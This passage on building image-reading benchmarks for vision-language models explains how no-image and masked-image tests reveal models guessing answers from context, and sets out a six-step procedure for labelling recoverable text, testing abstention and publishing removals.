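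A correct answer given without the image also doesn't prove that the model ignores the image when it has one. The answer "10 mg" looks the same whether the model read it or guessed it. For this reason, *Mirage Probes* (2026), which labels answers by comparing a model's responses with and without the image, treats the label as a proxy.

An item can pass the no-image test even if a model can answer it from the surroundings, without reading the relevant detail. *Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models on yes-or-no questions about objects in photographs. Without the image, accuracy was 50 to 57 per cent, close to chance, so these questions do need an image. But with three-quarters of the image blacked out, accuracy was still 76 to 81 per cent.

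The researchers also blacked out only the object in question. Qwen3-VL-8B answered that the object was present for 99 per cent of the original images and 94 per cent of the altered ones. The outline of a blacked-out object is a legitimate clue, but the figure was still 84 per cent when a black rectangle hid the outline too. Adding "unknown" as an answer option changed little. Even with no image, none of the models answered "unknown" to more than 11 per cent of the questions.

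Prescriptions have the same weakness if the drug's name appears only in the photograph. The item passes the no-image test because a model can't know the usual dose without knowing the drug. But a model that sees the photograph can read the name and supply the usual dose, even if the digit is illegible. Covering only the digit would expose this, because a model that still gives the right dose must have inferred it from the rest of the image or guessed it by luck.

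### A procedure for choosing images

A curator who filters by model performance first may discard images before anyone has established what is readable in them. The following order of checks avoids this.

1. Secure a clear source. Begin with a clean file or a sharp photograph of the same text, and check the reference transcription against it before looking at the degraded image. Faults in the reference then don't get mixed up with damage to the image. Include numbers, names and other text that is hard to predict.

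2. Label recoverability without context. Ask at least two people who don't know the original to transcribe each region from a crop, or to mark it as unreadable. Compare their answers with the source, since a confident reading can be wrong. Then show them the full image and record separately whether the surroundings determine the text. If the annotators disagree, a third person can decide without knowing who gave which answer, as in the prescription benchmark of Somil and colleagues. Quality scores can help choose which images people inspect first, but they shouldn't decide which ones to delete.

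3. Check each item without the image. Use the ordinary prompt, first with no image and then with only the target text covered. Label the items that models still answer correctly as predictable, and report them as a separate group.

4. Measure readable size. Test each model on random codes in a similar typeface, at several heights and with the same blur, through the same service that will run the benchmark. Use the results to separate errors on text that was too small for the model from errors on text it should have been able to read.

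5. Keep unrecoverable text as a separate abstention test. Count every unsupported answer as an invention, including the lucky ones, and leave these items out of the accuracy score. Mix in readable text from similar images, so that a model can't do well by refusing everything.

6. Publish what was removed. List each item with the reason and the person or model that made the decision, and give scores with and without the removed items. Where a model made the decision, have people check a random sample. The developers of PureDocBench kept the full scores in their main results and released their decisions page by page, so other researchers can use the 83 unreadable images to test whether models abstain.
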